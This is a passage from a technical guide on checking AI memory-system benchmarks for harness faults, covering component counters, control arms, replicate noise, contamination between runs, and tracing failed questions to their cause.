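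Before accepting a comparison, Son and colleagues send one query with memory on and one with memory off. The first query's record must contain the memory search, and the second's must not. Testing only with memory off would prove little, because an unconfigured memory store also returns no memories.

These tests miss a mode that runs with the wrong settings, such as keyword search with too little weight in the combined ranking. If a product doesn't let the operator turn its modes on and off, the next best evidence is a count of how often each mode ran.

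### Counters for every claimed component

In the UCLA-led study, traces were stored in memory, but no code ever read them. That memory would have passed IBM's check for growth, but a count of memory reads would have been zero in both arms.

Son and colleagues now recommend a counter for every component that a paper claims to use. The run summary has to print each one and confirm that it is above zero. A line in a log isn't enough, since nobody may read it. An invented summary for a run with 1,540 questions might look like this:

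```
component          calls   succeeded   changed the result
embedding search   1,540       1,540                1,540
keyword search     1,540       1,540                    0   CHECK
reranker           1,540           0                    0   FAIL
memory of past
  reasoning            0           0                    0   FAIL
```

The keyword index may be empty, every request to the reranker failed, and no code read the memory of past reasoning. A single column for calls would not have shown the first two faults.

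A zero in the last column can be correct. The memory in the UCLA-led study returned a trace only if an earlier question was similar enough to the current one. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, 86% of questions had such a match. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, none did, so a memory that worked correctly would have returned nothing.

Counters can fail too. The team's cost counter was on a code path that the benchmark didn't use, so 38 published figures came out as zero. A missing or zero count should therefore block publication of the summary until someone explains it. Even a correct counter doesn't measure quality, so a component that returns the wrong text 1,540 times would still pass this check.

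### MemPalace's 96.6%

Counters would also have made MemPalace's best-known result easier to interpret. MemPalace files conversations into "wings" for people and projects and "rooms" for topics, borrowing from the memory palace technique of remembering things by placing them in an imagined building. Many readers took the system's 96.6% recall on LongMemEval as evidence that this structure works.

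Vectorize published one of the most detailed critiques, but the same article recommends Hindsight, a competing system that Vectorize makes. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* is a better source because it is an independent analysis of the code by two people with no rival product in the comparison. The paper found that wings and rooms are labels on documents in one ChromaDB collection, and that searching a room means filtering by its label. The 96.6% came from ChromaDB's default embedding model searching the original text. ChromaDB reproduces the figure without any palace structure.

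Recall fell to 89.4% with the room feature on, and was 84.2% with AAAK, the project's compressed text format. Rooms may have lowered recall because some sessions were filed under a different room from the one the search favoured. Vectorize's *MemPalace Benchmarks Debunked* adds that the 96.6% run didn't use the knowledge graph or the layered loading of memories either.

That run worked correctly, and the figure is a fair measure of plain search over the original text. The mistake was crediting the figure to the palace. Readers could have spotted this from a summary showing zero room searches, and running bare ChromaDB as a separate arm would have shown that the structure added nothing.

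The maintainers have corrected much of this. MemPalace now labels the 96.6% as raw semantic search. Its *History, Corrections, and Public Notices* (2026) records that the project rewrote its benchmark tables on 14 April 2026, after an audit found that they listed MemPalace's retrieval recall in the same columns as competitors' answer accuracy.

### A small end-to-end sample

The last step is to run perhaps 30 questions, including some of every type, through the complete harness. This run should use as many parallel workers as the full run, because questions sent one at a time may never hit a rate limit. The harness must save the retrieved text, final prompt, reply and score for each question.

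One check to pass before the full run is IBM's minimum number of model calls per task. In the run where every task failed after one call, a minimum of two would have stopped the harness on the first task. For a simple question-answering harness, the minimum might be one successful search, one answer and one judgment per question. Counting successes rather than attempts matters because a rejected request is also an attempt.

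The scoring code needs its own test. For each question type, the operator can submit the reference answer, which should pass, and an obviously wrong answer, which should fail. AutoMem's scorer would have failed both checks because it rejected correct dates and accepted any reply to an adversarial question.

Someone should then read all 30 records. This is the best chance to notice a fault that nobody thought to write a check for, such as a prompt that repeats the right memory but omits the question. The score is of little use at this stage. At 75% accuracy, the standard error on 30 questions is about eight percentage points, so the sample can't rank two systems or reveal a fault that lowers accuracy by a few points.

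### When to stop a run and when to continue

A failed check should always keep the full run from starting, since fixing the fault at that point takes little work. Once the run has started, whether to stop it depends on how many questions the failure will affect.

A harness can follow IBM's advice to fail loudly without stopping for every error. If one question still times out after several retries, an alert and a blank score are enough. But a rejected setting or a missing address should end the run immediately.

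Several failures in a row also suggest a common cause. If each question had an independent 1% chance of failing, five consecutive failures would occur in fewer than one in a million runs of 1,540 questions. A harness can pause after five failures and resume when the service recovers. This would have saved most of the 17 questions that one arm of the UCLA-led study lost to a server outage, and the operator could have rerun the first five.

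Ingestion failures need a stricter rule than failed answers, because one LoCoMo conversation has about 154 scored questions and a failure to load it can affect all of them. The operator should repair the store before asking any questions. If the memory system itself can't load the conversation, even after a retry, the run can continue with that failure recorded, because users would face it too.

Long runs can also stop without an error. Some of IBM's evaluations ran for hours through a corporate proxy and stopped whenever the network went idle. The team's remedy is a watchdog, a small program that raises an alarm when progress stops. It should count finished questions instead of checking that the process is still running. An alarm for unusually fast progress is also useful, because a run finishes early if every task fails on its first call.

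The operator should write down these limits before the run and apply them to every arm without looking at the scores. Otherwise, the operator may be tempted to stop and repair a favoured system whenever its score looks low, but accept a competitor's low score. Son and colleagues apply their checks with a script and report a run that fails any of them as missing rather than giving it a score.

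## Control runs that separate a real difference from a fault

A harness can pass every check on a small corpus and still treat two systems differently in the full run. Control arms help expose this fault. They are extra conditions run through the same harness as the memory systems, and the operator can roughly predict their scores. A score far from the prediction means that either the harness or the prediction is wrong.

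*MemDerive* (2026), a benchmark for memory over changing data, has three control arms, in which the answering model gets the question alone, the whole history, or only the events that contribute to the answer. Every arm uses the same answering and judging prompts. A fuller set also includes plain retrieval and a second copy of one of the systems.

### No memory, the full conversation and the correct evidence

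*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) reports results for these arms on 100 questions. A model got 19 right from the question alone, 37 with a history of about 7,000 tokens, and 97 with evidence selected using the reference answer. All 19 stayed correct when the history was added. If the harness had been supplying the wrong history, few new answers would have become correct, and the model might have gotten some of the 19 wrong.

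The gap between 37 and 97 is harder to interpret because the arms used different prompts, so some of it may come from the prompt rather than the evidence. An operator who wants to interpret such gaps should change only the context between arms.

The full-conversation arm skips the memory system entirely, so ingestion, embedding and index faults can't affect it, but its score isn't an upper limit for memory systems. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the full conversation with RAW-RAG, a plain retrieval baseline, on MEME, a benchmark about facts that change. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the full conversation scored 63.17% and RAW-RAG 43.19%. With GPT-4o-mini, RAW-RAG did better, scoring 39.30% to the full conversation's 29.31%. So a memory system that beats the full conversation isn't suspicious if the answering model handles long prompts badly.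 *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), which tests memory for questions about models of buildings, also found that more context does not automatically help.

Giving the answering model the correct evidence tests how well it and the judge work when retrieval is perfect. A low score can mean a broken prompt, a broken judge, wrong reference answers or a weak model. When Bao and colleagues supplied the evidence on MEME, GPT-4o-mini scored 50.50% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 85.48%. On questions where a change in one fact alters another, they scored 1.83% and 82.32%. A memory system that scores 2% on those questions with GPT-4o-mini may be retrieving all the correct evidence.

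This arm can also score higher than the full conversation without any fault in the harness. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) explains that selecting the evidence removes filler and sessions that look relevant but aren't.

*SubtleMemory* (2026) adds an arm between the one that supplies the correct evidence and the one that uses normal retrieval. The system writes the full history into its memory as usual, but the harness then gives the answering model the stored items that came from the right sessions. If this arm scores well below the correct-evidence arm, the system lost information while writing. If normal retrieval scores well below this arm, the information is in the store but the search doesn't find it.

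An irrelevant memory can serve as a placebo. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a relevant memory turned failure into success in 36.0% of cases, compared with 6.8% for a matched irrelevant memory and 9.4% for a random one. Some comparisons also padded the prompts to equal length. A placebo arm is useful when turning memory on also changes the prompt, for example by adding instructions. If irrelevant memories help as much as relevant ones, the gain probably comes from something other than the content of the memories.

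### Plain retrieval with and without keyword search

A memory system that extracts facts or builds a graph should justify the extra work, so the comparison needs a control that only searches the original text. Sheverev and colleagues recommend two versions, one with embeddings alone and one that adds BM25, because they consider embeddings alone too weak a baseline. In their test on Transformer papers, adding BM25 let Simple RAG catch up with systems that took hours to load the same material. Simple RAG had loaded it in about a minute and a half.

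A plain-retrieval arm can also be faulty or badly configured, which makes every memory system look good by comparison. Bao and colleagues collected LoCoMo scores from several papers that used GPT-4o-mini and asked for short answers. The table shows the scores from the Mem0 paper, from the paper on a competing system called Nemori, and from their own run.

| Arm | Mem0 paper | Nemori paper | Bao and colleagues |
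|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 72.90% | 72.30% | – |
| Plain retrieval | 60.97% | 30.20% | 85.78% |
| Mem0 | 66.88% | 61.30% | – |
| Zep | 65.99% | 58.50% | – |
| Nemori | – | 74.40% | – |

The full-conversation scores in the first two columns differ by only 0.6 points, so the answering and judging stages were probably similar. The plain-retrieval scores differ by more than 30 points, most likely because the retrieval itself differed. The table doesn't show whether a bug or a choice of settings caused this. Nemori scores 44 points above the plain retrieval in its own paper and 11 points below Bao and colleagues' version.

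Retrieval settings alone can change a score considerably. The Mem0 paper's figure comes from retrieving two 256-token chunks, while RAW-RAG retrieves 128 windows of that size and uses a reranker to choose 15. On another benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, RAW-RAG's score fell by 3.9 points without the reranker and by 11.7 when it returned only one item. Bao and colleagues also reviewed 14 earlier papers and found that several had tested plain retrieval with coarse chunks, few results or no reranker.

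The rankings that include RAW-RAG call for some caution because many competitors' scores are published figures, not results from rerunning those systems. The settings were aligned, but that can't rule out faults in the harnesses that produced the published scores. On LongMemEval, RAW-RAG leads the next system by 0.13 points, less than one question out of 500.

### The same system entered twice

The operator can also enter one system under two names, with separate ingestion and storage for each. The two copies should score about the same. If they don't, the harness may be treating arms differently because of their name, their position in the schedule or state left by an earlier arm.

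Some disagreement between identical agents is normal. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) compared runs of identical agents that differed only in their random seed. At the 5% level, 3 of 52 pairs differed significantly, close to the 2.6 expected by chance. The pairs shared some runs, so this is only a rough check of the test. One pair of copies that agree is also weak evidence that the harness is sound. The check is more useful if the second copy runs at the end of the schedule, where it can reveal changes in the server during the run.

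Two copies that use the same adapter also share its bugs. They can agree perfectly while both lose every speaker's name.

The table lists the orderings to expect from all these arms. No violation proves a fault, so the table also gives innocent explanations.

| Expected result | Fault to suspect otherwise | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct evidence scores well above no memory | Evidence missing from the prompt, or a broken judge | The model already knows the answers or can't reason from the evidence |
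| The full conversation scores above no memory | A truncated context or the wrong conversation | The model handles long prompts badly |
| The memory system scores above no memory | An empty store, hidden errors or results lost before the prompt | The questions don't depend on memory |
| Correct evidence scores at least as well as the memory system | Wrong evidence labels, different prompts or stored answers | The labels omit other useful passages |
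| The memory system scores at least as well as plain retrieval | Failed writes, missing dates or unfinished indexing | The system discards details that the questions need |
| Keyword search changes what plain retrieval returns | A missing or empty keyword index | Very few items match the query |
| Two copies of one system score about the same | Shared storage or an effect of run order | Chance |

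### Runs that retrieved their own earlier answers

The UCLA-led study of persistent memory by Son and colleagues had a fault that a second copy would have exposed. A fixed random seed gave repeated runs the same questions, so the agent could retrieve its own earlier conclusions. The store had accumulated 48,915 reasoning traces for 2,856 questions, about 17 per question.

Clearing the traces lowered one score by more than a fifth. Developers are less likely to look for this kind of fault, because fixing it makes their system look worse.

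The old results already contained a sign of the problem. On MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions often mention the same people and places, Son and colleagues had six groups of repeated runs, three with two runs and three with three. In all six, every run scored higher than the one before. If the order had been random, the probability of this would have been

(1/2!)³ × (1/3!)³ = 1/1,728 ≈ 0.0006

On a dataset with less overlap between questions, only one of four groups showed the pattern. Anyone who has kept the dates and scores of old runs can do this test without rerunning anything.

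The team now searches the store for the test questions before each run and clears the traces before each arm. It leaves the source documents in place, because removing them would make retrieval artificially easy. Separate storage is another option. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a memory benchmark for programming agents, gives each combination of model, seed, condition, run and code repository its own memory.

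Each arm has to start with a clean memory, and clearing the chat history isn't enough to ensure that. In Goel and colleagues' harness, resetting the messages leaves the stored memory intact, which is deliberate on benchmarks where an agent should learn from one task to the next. For LoCoMo, an operator could restore the same snapshot of the loaded conversations before each arm.

With the traces cleared, the agent had little left to remember because the questions were unrelated. Son and colleagues calculated that recall could return something for only 24% of the questions in six of their datasets. The remaining questions served as a control because memory could not have affected them. On those questions, the two arms differed by 0.009 (95% interval −0.007 to +0.026), as expected if nothing else had changed. Where recall was possible, the effect was −0.012, but the interval ran from −0.073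 to +0.046. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether this memory would help on questions that share a history.

### A parser that one arm had and the other lacked

The same project found an apparent gain of +0.370 for memory on MMLU-Pro. The harness uses a parser to extract the chosen letter from the model's reply to each multiple-choice question, and Son and colleagues had fixed that parser in only one arm. The difference fell to +0.010 once both arms used the same parser.

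In one evaluation, the original switch for turning memory off also moved the agent from a server into the test program, changed the source of evidence and loaded different software packages. The team now saves the complete request that each arm sends and compares the two. The requests should differ only in the field that turns memory on or off.

This comparison covers only what happens before the model replies. Parsing happens afterwards, so the operator should also run one set of saved replies through both arms' parsers and scoring code, which should produce identical scores.

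Comparing requests can't reveal an effect of time. The arm with memory always ran first, which is one reason the team couldn't explain the extra failures in the other arm. The server had slowed by a factor of about 3.5 over several days, but the two arms in each pair ran at nearly the same speed, so the slowdown doesn't account for those failures.

Son and colleagues recommend alternating the order of the runs. With two runs per arm, the schedule A, B, B, A cancels any steady drift because each arm's positions add up to five (1 + 4 and 2 + 3), but it doesn't cancel a sudden outage that hits only one run. Switching arms every few questions would spread an outage more evenly between them, as long as the arms have separate memories.

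### Turning retrieval off without changing anything else

Before Odmark and colleagues ran a controlled test of their repair agent, an analysis of a month of real incidents suggested that retrieving past reports improved the agent's results by 19%. The analysis compared incidents where the agent had retrieved relevant reports with incidents where it hadn't.

Relevant reports exist only for incidents that resemble earlier ones, and the agent may handle familiar incidents better even without reading the reports. The 19% therefore combined the effect of retrieval with the difference between familiar and new incidents. The same problem can arise in memory comparisons when a system is scored only on the questions for which it returned something.

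The team gave both arms the same three types of incident to make the comparison fair. The control arm kept the whole retrieval path but replaced the embedding model with a hash function, which turns text into repeatable numbers unrelated to its meaning. A threshold discarded every stored report more than 0.40 away from the query. No report was close enough, so the agent received none.

The threshold is essential because without it the agent would have received random reports, which could have made it perform worse than an agent with none. If the threshold refers to cosine distance, it works because the distance between two random embeddings is close to 1. The embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, and two random vectors of that size, centred on zero, have a cosine similarity of about 0, give or take 1/√1024 ≈ 0.03.

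Other versions of this trick could fail. If the hash produced only positive numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1, unrelated reports would typically have a similarity of 0.75, or a distance of 0.25, and would pass the threshold. A hash also gives identical texts identical vectors, so in the UCLA-led study, which stored traces under the question itself, repeating a question would still have retrieved its old answer. The harness should confirm that the control arm received zero items on every question.

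With 60 runs in each arm, the average score was 0.801 with retrieval and 0.762 without, a small and non-significant gain of 3.9 points. Odmark and colleagues blame selection bias for the fall from 19%, and it very likely explains a large part of it. But the 19% came from real incidents and the second figure from faults the team introduced on purpose, so the drop doesn't measure the bias exactly.

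The effect of retrieval also varied between incidents, which the pooled result does not show. Retrieval raised the score by a significant 0.058 for a missing security key. For a processor limit set too low, it appeared to raise the score by 0.091, but a repeat with 40 runs per arm showed a drop of 0.031. Another type of incident had shown a gain of 0.41 with three runs per arm because the control runs happened to time out. With 40 runs, the gain was 0.003.

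### Different agents around the memory

A memory method for agents usually comes with its own scaffold, which is the prompts and code that run the model. Jayaram and colleagues compared IBM's memory library with Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), which builds a playbook of advice from past tasks. Both methods used DeepSeek-V3.2 on AppWorld, but ACE's scaffold had a different prompt with longer worked examples.

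| System | No memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's library | 79.8% | 89.3% | +9.5 points |
| ACE | 72.0% | 80.4% | +8.4 points |

IBM's final score was 8.9 points higher, but 7.8 of those points were there before either agent had any memory. The gains from memory differ by 1.1 points, or about two tasks out of 168. Jayaram and colleagues call the two memories' contributions comparable and now keep the scaffold fixed when they compare methods.

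Subtracting each system's own baseline is better than comparing final scores, but it doesn't account for how many failures each baseline left to fix. IBM's agent started with fewer failures, and its memory removed 47% of them (9.5 out of 20.2 points), while ACE removed 30% (8.4 out of 28.0). By that measure IBM has a clear lead again, and neither measure is obviously better. Running both memories in both scaffolds would show whether the memory causes the lead.

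### Matching the amount of retrieved text

A memory system that selects poorly can still score well if it returns a longer context. When Sheverev and colleagues set a target of 30,000 characters of context for every system on the papers about AI memory, Graphiti fell from first place (8.04, with about 2.55 million characters per question) to last (5.27). Simple RAG scored 7.25, Theoria 7.19 and Mem0 6.97, with differences within the noise.

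The smaller arm returned less text, and the team had also switched off the original papers in it because a single paper would have exceeded the limit. That left only the facts and entity descriptions from Graphiti's graph. The loss of 2.77 points could come from either change or both, so it doesn't show that Graphiti had won only because it returned so much text.

The other budgets give a hint. The table shows what happened when the team asked for different amounts of the graph's output.

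| Target | Characters returned | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 21,000 | 5.05 |
| 30,000 | 59,000 | 5.27 |
| 50,000 | 96,000 | 5.19 |

More than four times as much text made almost no difference, which suggests that losing the papers' own wording mattered more than the limit. An arm that cut the retrieved papers into passages and kept the best 30,000 characters would test this directly. The result also depends on the material. On 80 of the Transformer papers, the graph's output alone scored 7.87 at the same target, close to Simple RAG's 8.02.

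Systems can miss the target number of characters, as Graphiti did by a factor of about two, so Sheverev and colleagues recommend reporting the number actually returned. They also keep the results at normal settings, because those results describe the product as a developer would first use it.

An equal token limit can raise scores as well as lower them. When Bao and colleagues capped RAW-RAG at 5,000 tokens on LongMemEval, its accuracy rose from 87.53% to 89.20%. A harness that applied such a cap to only one arm could give that arm a small lead.

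### What repeated runs can and cannot reveal

Replicates are repeated runs of an unchanged configuration. They measure the noise floor, which is how much results differ when nothing has changed. Jayaram and colleagues found that about 32 of 168 AppWorld tasks switched between success and failure across identical runs, although the total number of successes barely changed. If each switch were equally likely to go either way, the net difference would have a standard deviation of √32, or about 5.7 tasks. The team treats gaps of fewer than about five tasks as noise, but a more cautious threshold might be two standard deviations, or about eleven tasks.

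Son and colleagues estimated their noise from groups of two to four runs. The standard deviation was 0.046 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, which gives a 95% band of about ±0.09 to ±0.10 around a single score. Every difference they had planned to report between their system and the baselines was smaller than that. The band for the difference between two single runs is √2 times wider, or about ±0.13 to ±0.14, unless the noise affects both runs alike. Resampling the questions within one run had underestimated the uncertainty by about half.

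Much of that noise came from a fault. The team had measured it while runs could still retrieve answers from earlier runs, so scores drifted upwards from one run to the next. After the team began clearing the traces, the standard deviation across four new runs was 0.003 on one dataset and 0.007 on the other. After a later repair to the server, all four runs on each dataset were identical. An unusually wide spread is therefore worth investigating before anyone accepts it as the noise floor.

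Replicates can reveal faults that vary between runs, such as rate limits, contamination or an IVFFlat index that groups the data differently each time it is built. They can't reveal a fault that is the same in every run. The average of n replicates is

average score = true score + constant error + (random error / √n)

where the random error is the typical deviation of one run. More runs shrink only the last term. Suppose an adapter fault always lowers a system's score from 75% to 65%, and single runs vary by about one point. Ten runs would put the average at 65% with a standard error of 0.3 points, a very precise estimate of the wrong number. Some faults even reduce the noise. When a model rejects every request, all the replicates score exactly zero.

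If ten replicates answer questions from one loaded store, they share any damage that occurred during ingestion. Repeating the ingestion for each replicate can expose a write that fails only occasionally, but not an adapter that drops the date every time. To find that fault, the operator needs an arm that doesn't use the adapter, such as one that supplies the correct evidence with its dates attached.

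## Tracing a suspicious gap to the harness or to the system

A control run can show that a score is wrong without showing why. Finding the cause requires tracing individual questions through the saved records. This is slow, so it helps to know which results are worth checking this way.

### Signs that call for an investigation

| Sign | What to look at first |
|---|---|
| One category scores near 0% or 100% | The scoring code for that category |
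| A system scores below the no-memory arm | The text it added to the prompt |
| Many searches return nothing | The number of stored items and the error log |
| Different questions get identical answers | Whether each question reached the search and the prompt |
| A run is much faster or cheaper than the others | The number of successful model calls per question |

A suspicious gap can come from the scorer, as AutoMem's odd category scores did. Identical answers to different questions are a weaker sign of a bug when the answer is "I don't know", because that answer can fit many questions. Identical retrieved text for unrelated questions is more suspicious.

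All of these signs can appear without a harness bug. For example, memory sometimes makes answers worse. In one part of *MemSyco-Bench*, the questions have objective answers, but the earlier conversation contains a misleading belief held by the user. The model Qwen3-8B got 49.12% of these questions right without memory and 30.62% with the full dialogue.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) tests whether records of past work on a software project help a coding agent with new tasks. In 11 of 12 combinations of a model and a memory system, the agent did no better than the same model without memory. Part of the reason is that in 42.0% of the comparisons, the model had succeeded on all four of its attempts at the task without memory, so adding memory could not raise the score.

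A surprisingly good score needs the same scrutiny. Developers tend to stop debugging once a result looks right, so they are more likely to miss a fault that helps their own system, like Weft's parser error. An operator who traces 50 wrong answers should also trace some right ones. If a reply is correct even though the prompt contained none of the evidence, the model may have guessed, or the answer may have leaked in from an earlier run.

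### Following one failed question

Suppose a system failed the question "When did Nora move?" The correct answer is 9 June 2023. The operator checks six stages in order and stops at the first one that went wrong.

| Stage | Question to ask | Where to look if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Did the adapter send Nora's message, with her name and the date? | The adapter, or the dataset if the fact isn't there |
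| Store | Does a stored item contain the fact? | The memory system's extraction and updates |
| Search results | Did the search return that item? | The index, the search settings or the system's ranking |
| Prompt | Did the fact reach the answering model? | The code that formats and shortens the results |
| Answer | Did the model use the fact correctly? | The answering model and its instructions |
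| Mark | Did the judge mark the reply correctly? | The judge or the reference answer |

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *HoMe*, work backwards through a shorter version of this procedure. (They use "harness" to mean the memory system's own code, prompts and settings.) If the retrieved text contains the needed information, they blame the answering step. If only the store contains it, they blame retrieval, and if neither does, the construction of the memory. They also save a version of the store after every session. Comparing versions shows whether the system never wrote the fact or wrote it in one session and overwrote it in a later one.

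A test that checks only the answers can miss a silent failure, so it is important to inspect the store too. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system that kept giving plausible answers while connections between its components were broken.

Some questions depend on several facts, such as how many weeks passed between two events. *MemDerive* tests each fact and intermediate result separately and looks for a step that is wrong even though all its inputs are right. If the system has the wrong date for one event but subtracts correctly, the error comes from the date.

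The first broken stage shows where the fact disappeared, but not always whether the harness or the system lost it. If Nora's message reached the memory system but not the store, the system may have discarded it, or the adapter may have skipped a final call that saves pending messages. The operator can repeat the step outside the harness, using the same conversation and the maker's example code. If the fact survives there, the harness is probably at fault. Otherwise, the cause is the system or its default settings.

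### Sorting 100 failures

One traced question could be a fluke, so the next step is to trace a random sample of failures. In this invented example, system A scores 65% and system B scores 78% on 1,540 questions. The operator traces 100 failures from each.

| First broken stage | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 50 | 6 |
| Store | 8 | 12 |
| Search results | 22 | 61 |
| Prompt | 2 | 1 |
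| Answer | 13 | 15 |
| Mark | 5 | 5 |

In 50 of A's failures, half the total, the memory system never received the fact. In four of these, the dataset doesn't support the reference answer. In the other 46, the adapter didn't send the message containing the fact, and the operator finds that Iris wrote nearly all of the missing messages. Failures concentrated in one speaker's messages, one file or one message length usually come from code.

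The operator can estimate how much of the gap this explains. A failed 539 questions, and 46% of those is about 248. It got 1,001 of the remaining 1,292 questions right, or 77.5%. If A did equally well on the 248 after a repair, it would roughly tie with B. This assumes that A got none of the affected questions right by luck and that they are of average difficulty. Sampling error alone means the repaired score could be anywhere from about 74% to 81%, so the operator still has to fix the adapter and rerun the test. The table will then change, because the search will miss some of the facts that the adapter used to drop.

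B's failures mostly occur in the search. Before blaming B, the operator should compare its index with an exact search and confirm that the harness requested the planned number of results. If both checks pass, B's ranking is weak. Failures like B's are common. On four existing memory benchmarks, *MemSyco-Bench* found that 47.4–66.1% of all samples had a wrong answer and insufficient evidence in the retrieved text, while only 5.8–13.7% had a wrong answer despite sufficient evidence.

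*VibeMemBench* provides a real table of this kind. It sorts 231 cases in which a coding agent did worse with memory than without.

| First broken stage | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant history never entered the store | 37 | 16.0% |
| The search returned an unrelated record | 3 | 1.3% |
| The record was relevant, but the fix was missing or buried | 160 | 69.3% |
| The record was good, but the agent still failed | 31 | 13.4% |

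Two language models relabelled all the cases. They agreed exactly with the original labels on the first row but often disagreed about the boundary between the second and third rows. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was between 0.24 and 0.35, so broad categories are safer than fine ones.

A label can also suggest the wrong cause. Most of the harm from the poor records came from their length, although many also contained leftover instructions from old tasks, which had seemed a likely cause. Deleting those instructions recovered an average of 0.60 successful attempts out of four, while deleting the same number of other lines at random recovered 0.48.

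### Automatic tracing with EvalMem and MemTrace

Tracing hundreds of questions by hand takes days, and several teams have tried to automate it. *EvalMem* (2026) covers seven memory systems, three datasets and three answering models. For each question, one language-model examiner looks in the store for the fact needed to answer it. A second checks whether the system's own search returned that fact in usable form, and a third gives the answering model the correct evidence and checks the reply. A wrong answer can receive several of 11 defect codes, but a failed search doesn't count against retrieval if the fact was never in the store.

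On LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini, an average of 22.1% of all questions had a retrieval defect, 7.7% had a storage defect, and 6.5% had an answering defect. Retrieval defects were also the most common on the other datasets and with the other models.

The first examiner can easily mistake a failed search for a storage failure. In a test on LoCoMo, a simple search using only the question missed 29.8% of facts known to be in the store. Adding the evidence to the query and searching in several ways reduced the misses to 4.4%. Someone tracing by hand should search the store for words from both the question and the original message.

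*EvalMem* has no failure code for harness faults, although every system ran through an adapter. If an adapter had dropped Iris's messages, the examiners would have reported that the memory system failed to store facts. The paper's percentages show where losses occurred, but the harness could have caused some of them.

*MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) adds recording statements to a memory system's source code, so that each run produces a graph linking every operation to the data it read and wrote. An average graph has about 2,260 nodes. The aim is to find the earliest decisive error, the first faulty operation whose correction would have led to the right answer if every later step had worked.

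To build a test set, human annotators went through failures from Mem0, EverMemOS, plain retrieval and a long-context baseline until they had 40 genuine system failures for each. They also found 67 failures caused by errors in the benchmarks' questions or answers, and 3 caused by the judge. So about 30% of the 230 failures were not the system's fault. This share depends on the benchmarks and systems chosen, but it is large enough to justify checking the dataset and the judge's mark before blaming the system.

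Automatic tracing was much less reliable than the annotators. With GPT-5.4, it identified the type of error in 54.38% of the 160 cases and the exact operation in 38.13%. A variant that searches the records by keyword found the operation in 46.25%. In a test without the long-context baseline, adding the evidence messages and a description of the system raised the first method's rate from 44.17% to 58.33%.

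Even imperfect tracing can help with repairs. When Deng and colleagues used tracing to decide which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite, the system's LoCoMo score rose from 59.08% to 66.70%. Rewriting the prompts without tracing lowered the score to 44.73%. But to decide whether a published gap is real, a person should check each automatic diagnosis that the conclusion depends on.

### Facts that never came up

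LoCoMo's conversations are fixed, so every system gets the same facts. But in tests where an assistant talks to a simulated user, the fact being tested may never come up. *MEMAUDIT* separates this case from a memory failure. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave each of 50 simulated users 31 hidden characteristics, such as a preference for blunt feedback, and had an assistant help the users with ordinary tasks. A language model then tried to reconstruct the 1,550 characteristics from the assistant's memory.

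For each characteristic it couldn't recover, the method first checks whether the task could have brought it out, and then whether the conversation revealed it. It attributes the failure to the task if the first check fails, and to the memory if the conversation did reveal the characteristic. Otherwise, either the assistant never approached the topic or the simulated user didn't elaborate. With the memory system A-Mem, the reader recovered 950 characteristics from the full store. The method attributed 500 of the 600 failures to the memory, 45 to the task, 51 to the assistant and 4 to the simulated user.

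The count of 500 may be somewhat high. People reviewed 30 supposed memory failures from the study and confirmed that the conversation had revealed the characteristic in only 22 of them.

Ma and colleagues also found a result that looks impossible. For the system Mem-T, reading the whole store gave a recovery score of 0.130 out of 1, while reading only the top five search results gave 0.465, even though the whole store includes everything the search can return. The store averaged 471 items of about 1,015 characters each, more than the reading model could take in at once. The attribution method still recorded 1,219 memory failures for that run. The paper marks the result as diagnostic and not comparable with the others, but someone copying the number into another table could easily leave out that warning.

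### A separate label for harness failures

Odmark and colleagues label a run of their repair agent a "framework-error" when the test harness failed, such as when it crashed while deliberately breaking the cluster or a tool call went to the wrong place. They count wrong diagnoses and bad repairs as reasoning errors. They exclude framework errors from their claims about the agent and list them in a separate report on the harness's health.

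This keeps crashes from lowering the agent's score, but it wouldn't have exposed the team's faulty search index, which raised no exception.

The label can also bias the comparison. Suppose two systems each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the operator examines only the favoured system's failures. If 10 of them are harness errors, excluding them raises that system's score to 70 out of 90, or 77.8%. Even if every exclusion is justified, the gap of almost eight points exists only because nobody examined the other system's failures.

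To prevent this, the operator should define harness errors before the run by logged events, such as a timeout or a rejected request. The rule should apply to every arm and to questions with correct answers, since excluding only failures can never lower a score. Whoever handles unclear cases shouldn't know which system they come from. Rerunning the affected questions is better than excluding them, as with other failed questions.

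### When the default installation leaves a feature off

Some faults are hard to assign to the harness or the system even after the operator has found the exact line of code. In the comparison by Sheverev and colleagues, Mem0 ran without keyword search because a package was missing. If a product's standard instructions leave out such a package, and the product prints a warning and keeps running, its lower score could be called either a harness bug or a fair result.

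There is a good case for calling it fair, because developers who follow the instructions will get the same weaker search. The makers decided what the installer includes and whether a missing part stops the program. A competitor that includes everything has done useful work, and an evaluator who quietly repairs the other product hides that difference. Evaluators also tend to know some products better than others, so they are unlikely to repair them all equally well.

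If a missing package kept keyword search from running, a table that lists the product as using hybrid retrieval is wrong. A reader who wants to know whether extracting facts works better than storing raw text also learns little from that result. Many developers would see the warning about the package on their first run and install it within a minute, but an evaluator can miss the warning among thousands of log lines. If the package is missing only from the evaluator's machine, the fault clearly belongs to the harness.

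One side is asking how well a product works as installed, and the other is asking how well a method works at its best. To test the first, the operator follows the public instructions on a clean machine, changes nothing and records every warning. To test the second, the operator confirms that each advertised feature is running and puts the same effort into choosing settings for every system.

The choice of embedding model can change a ranking. *EvalMem* gave all seven systems the same embedding model for its main comparison, then repeated the LoCoMo test with each system's default model. Accuracy changed by 1.2 to 6.8 points in the six systems affected by the switch.

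| System | Same embedding model for all | Each system's own | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiMem | 75.3% | 75.3% | 0.0 |
| O-Mem | 74.9% | 69.8% | −5.1 |
| EverMemOS | 72.4% | 76.0% | +3.6 |
| MemOS | 70.1% | 72.9% | +2.8 |
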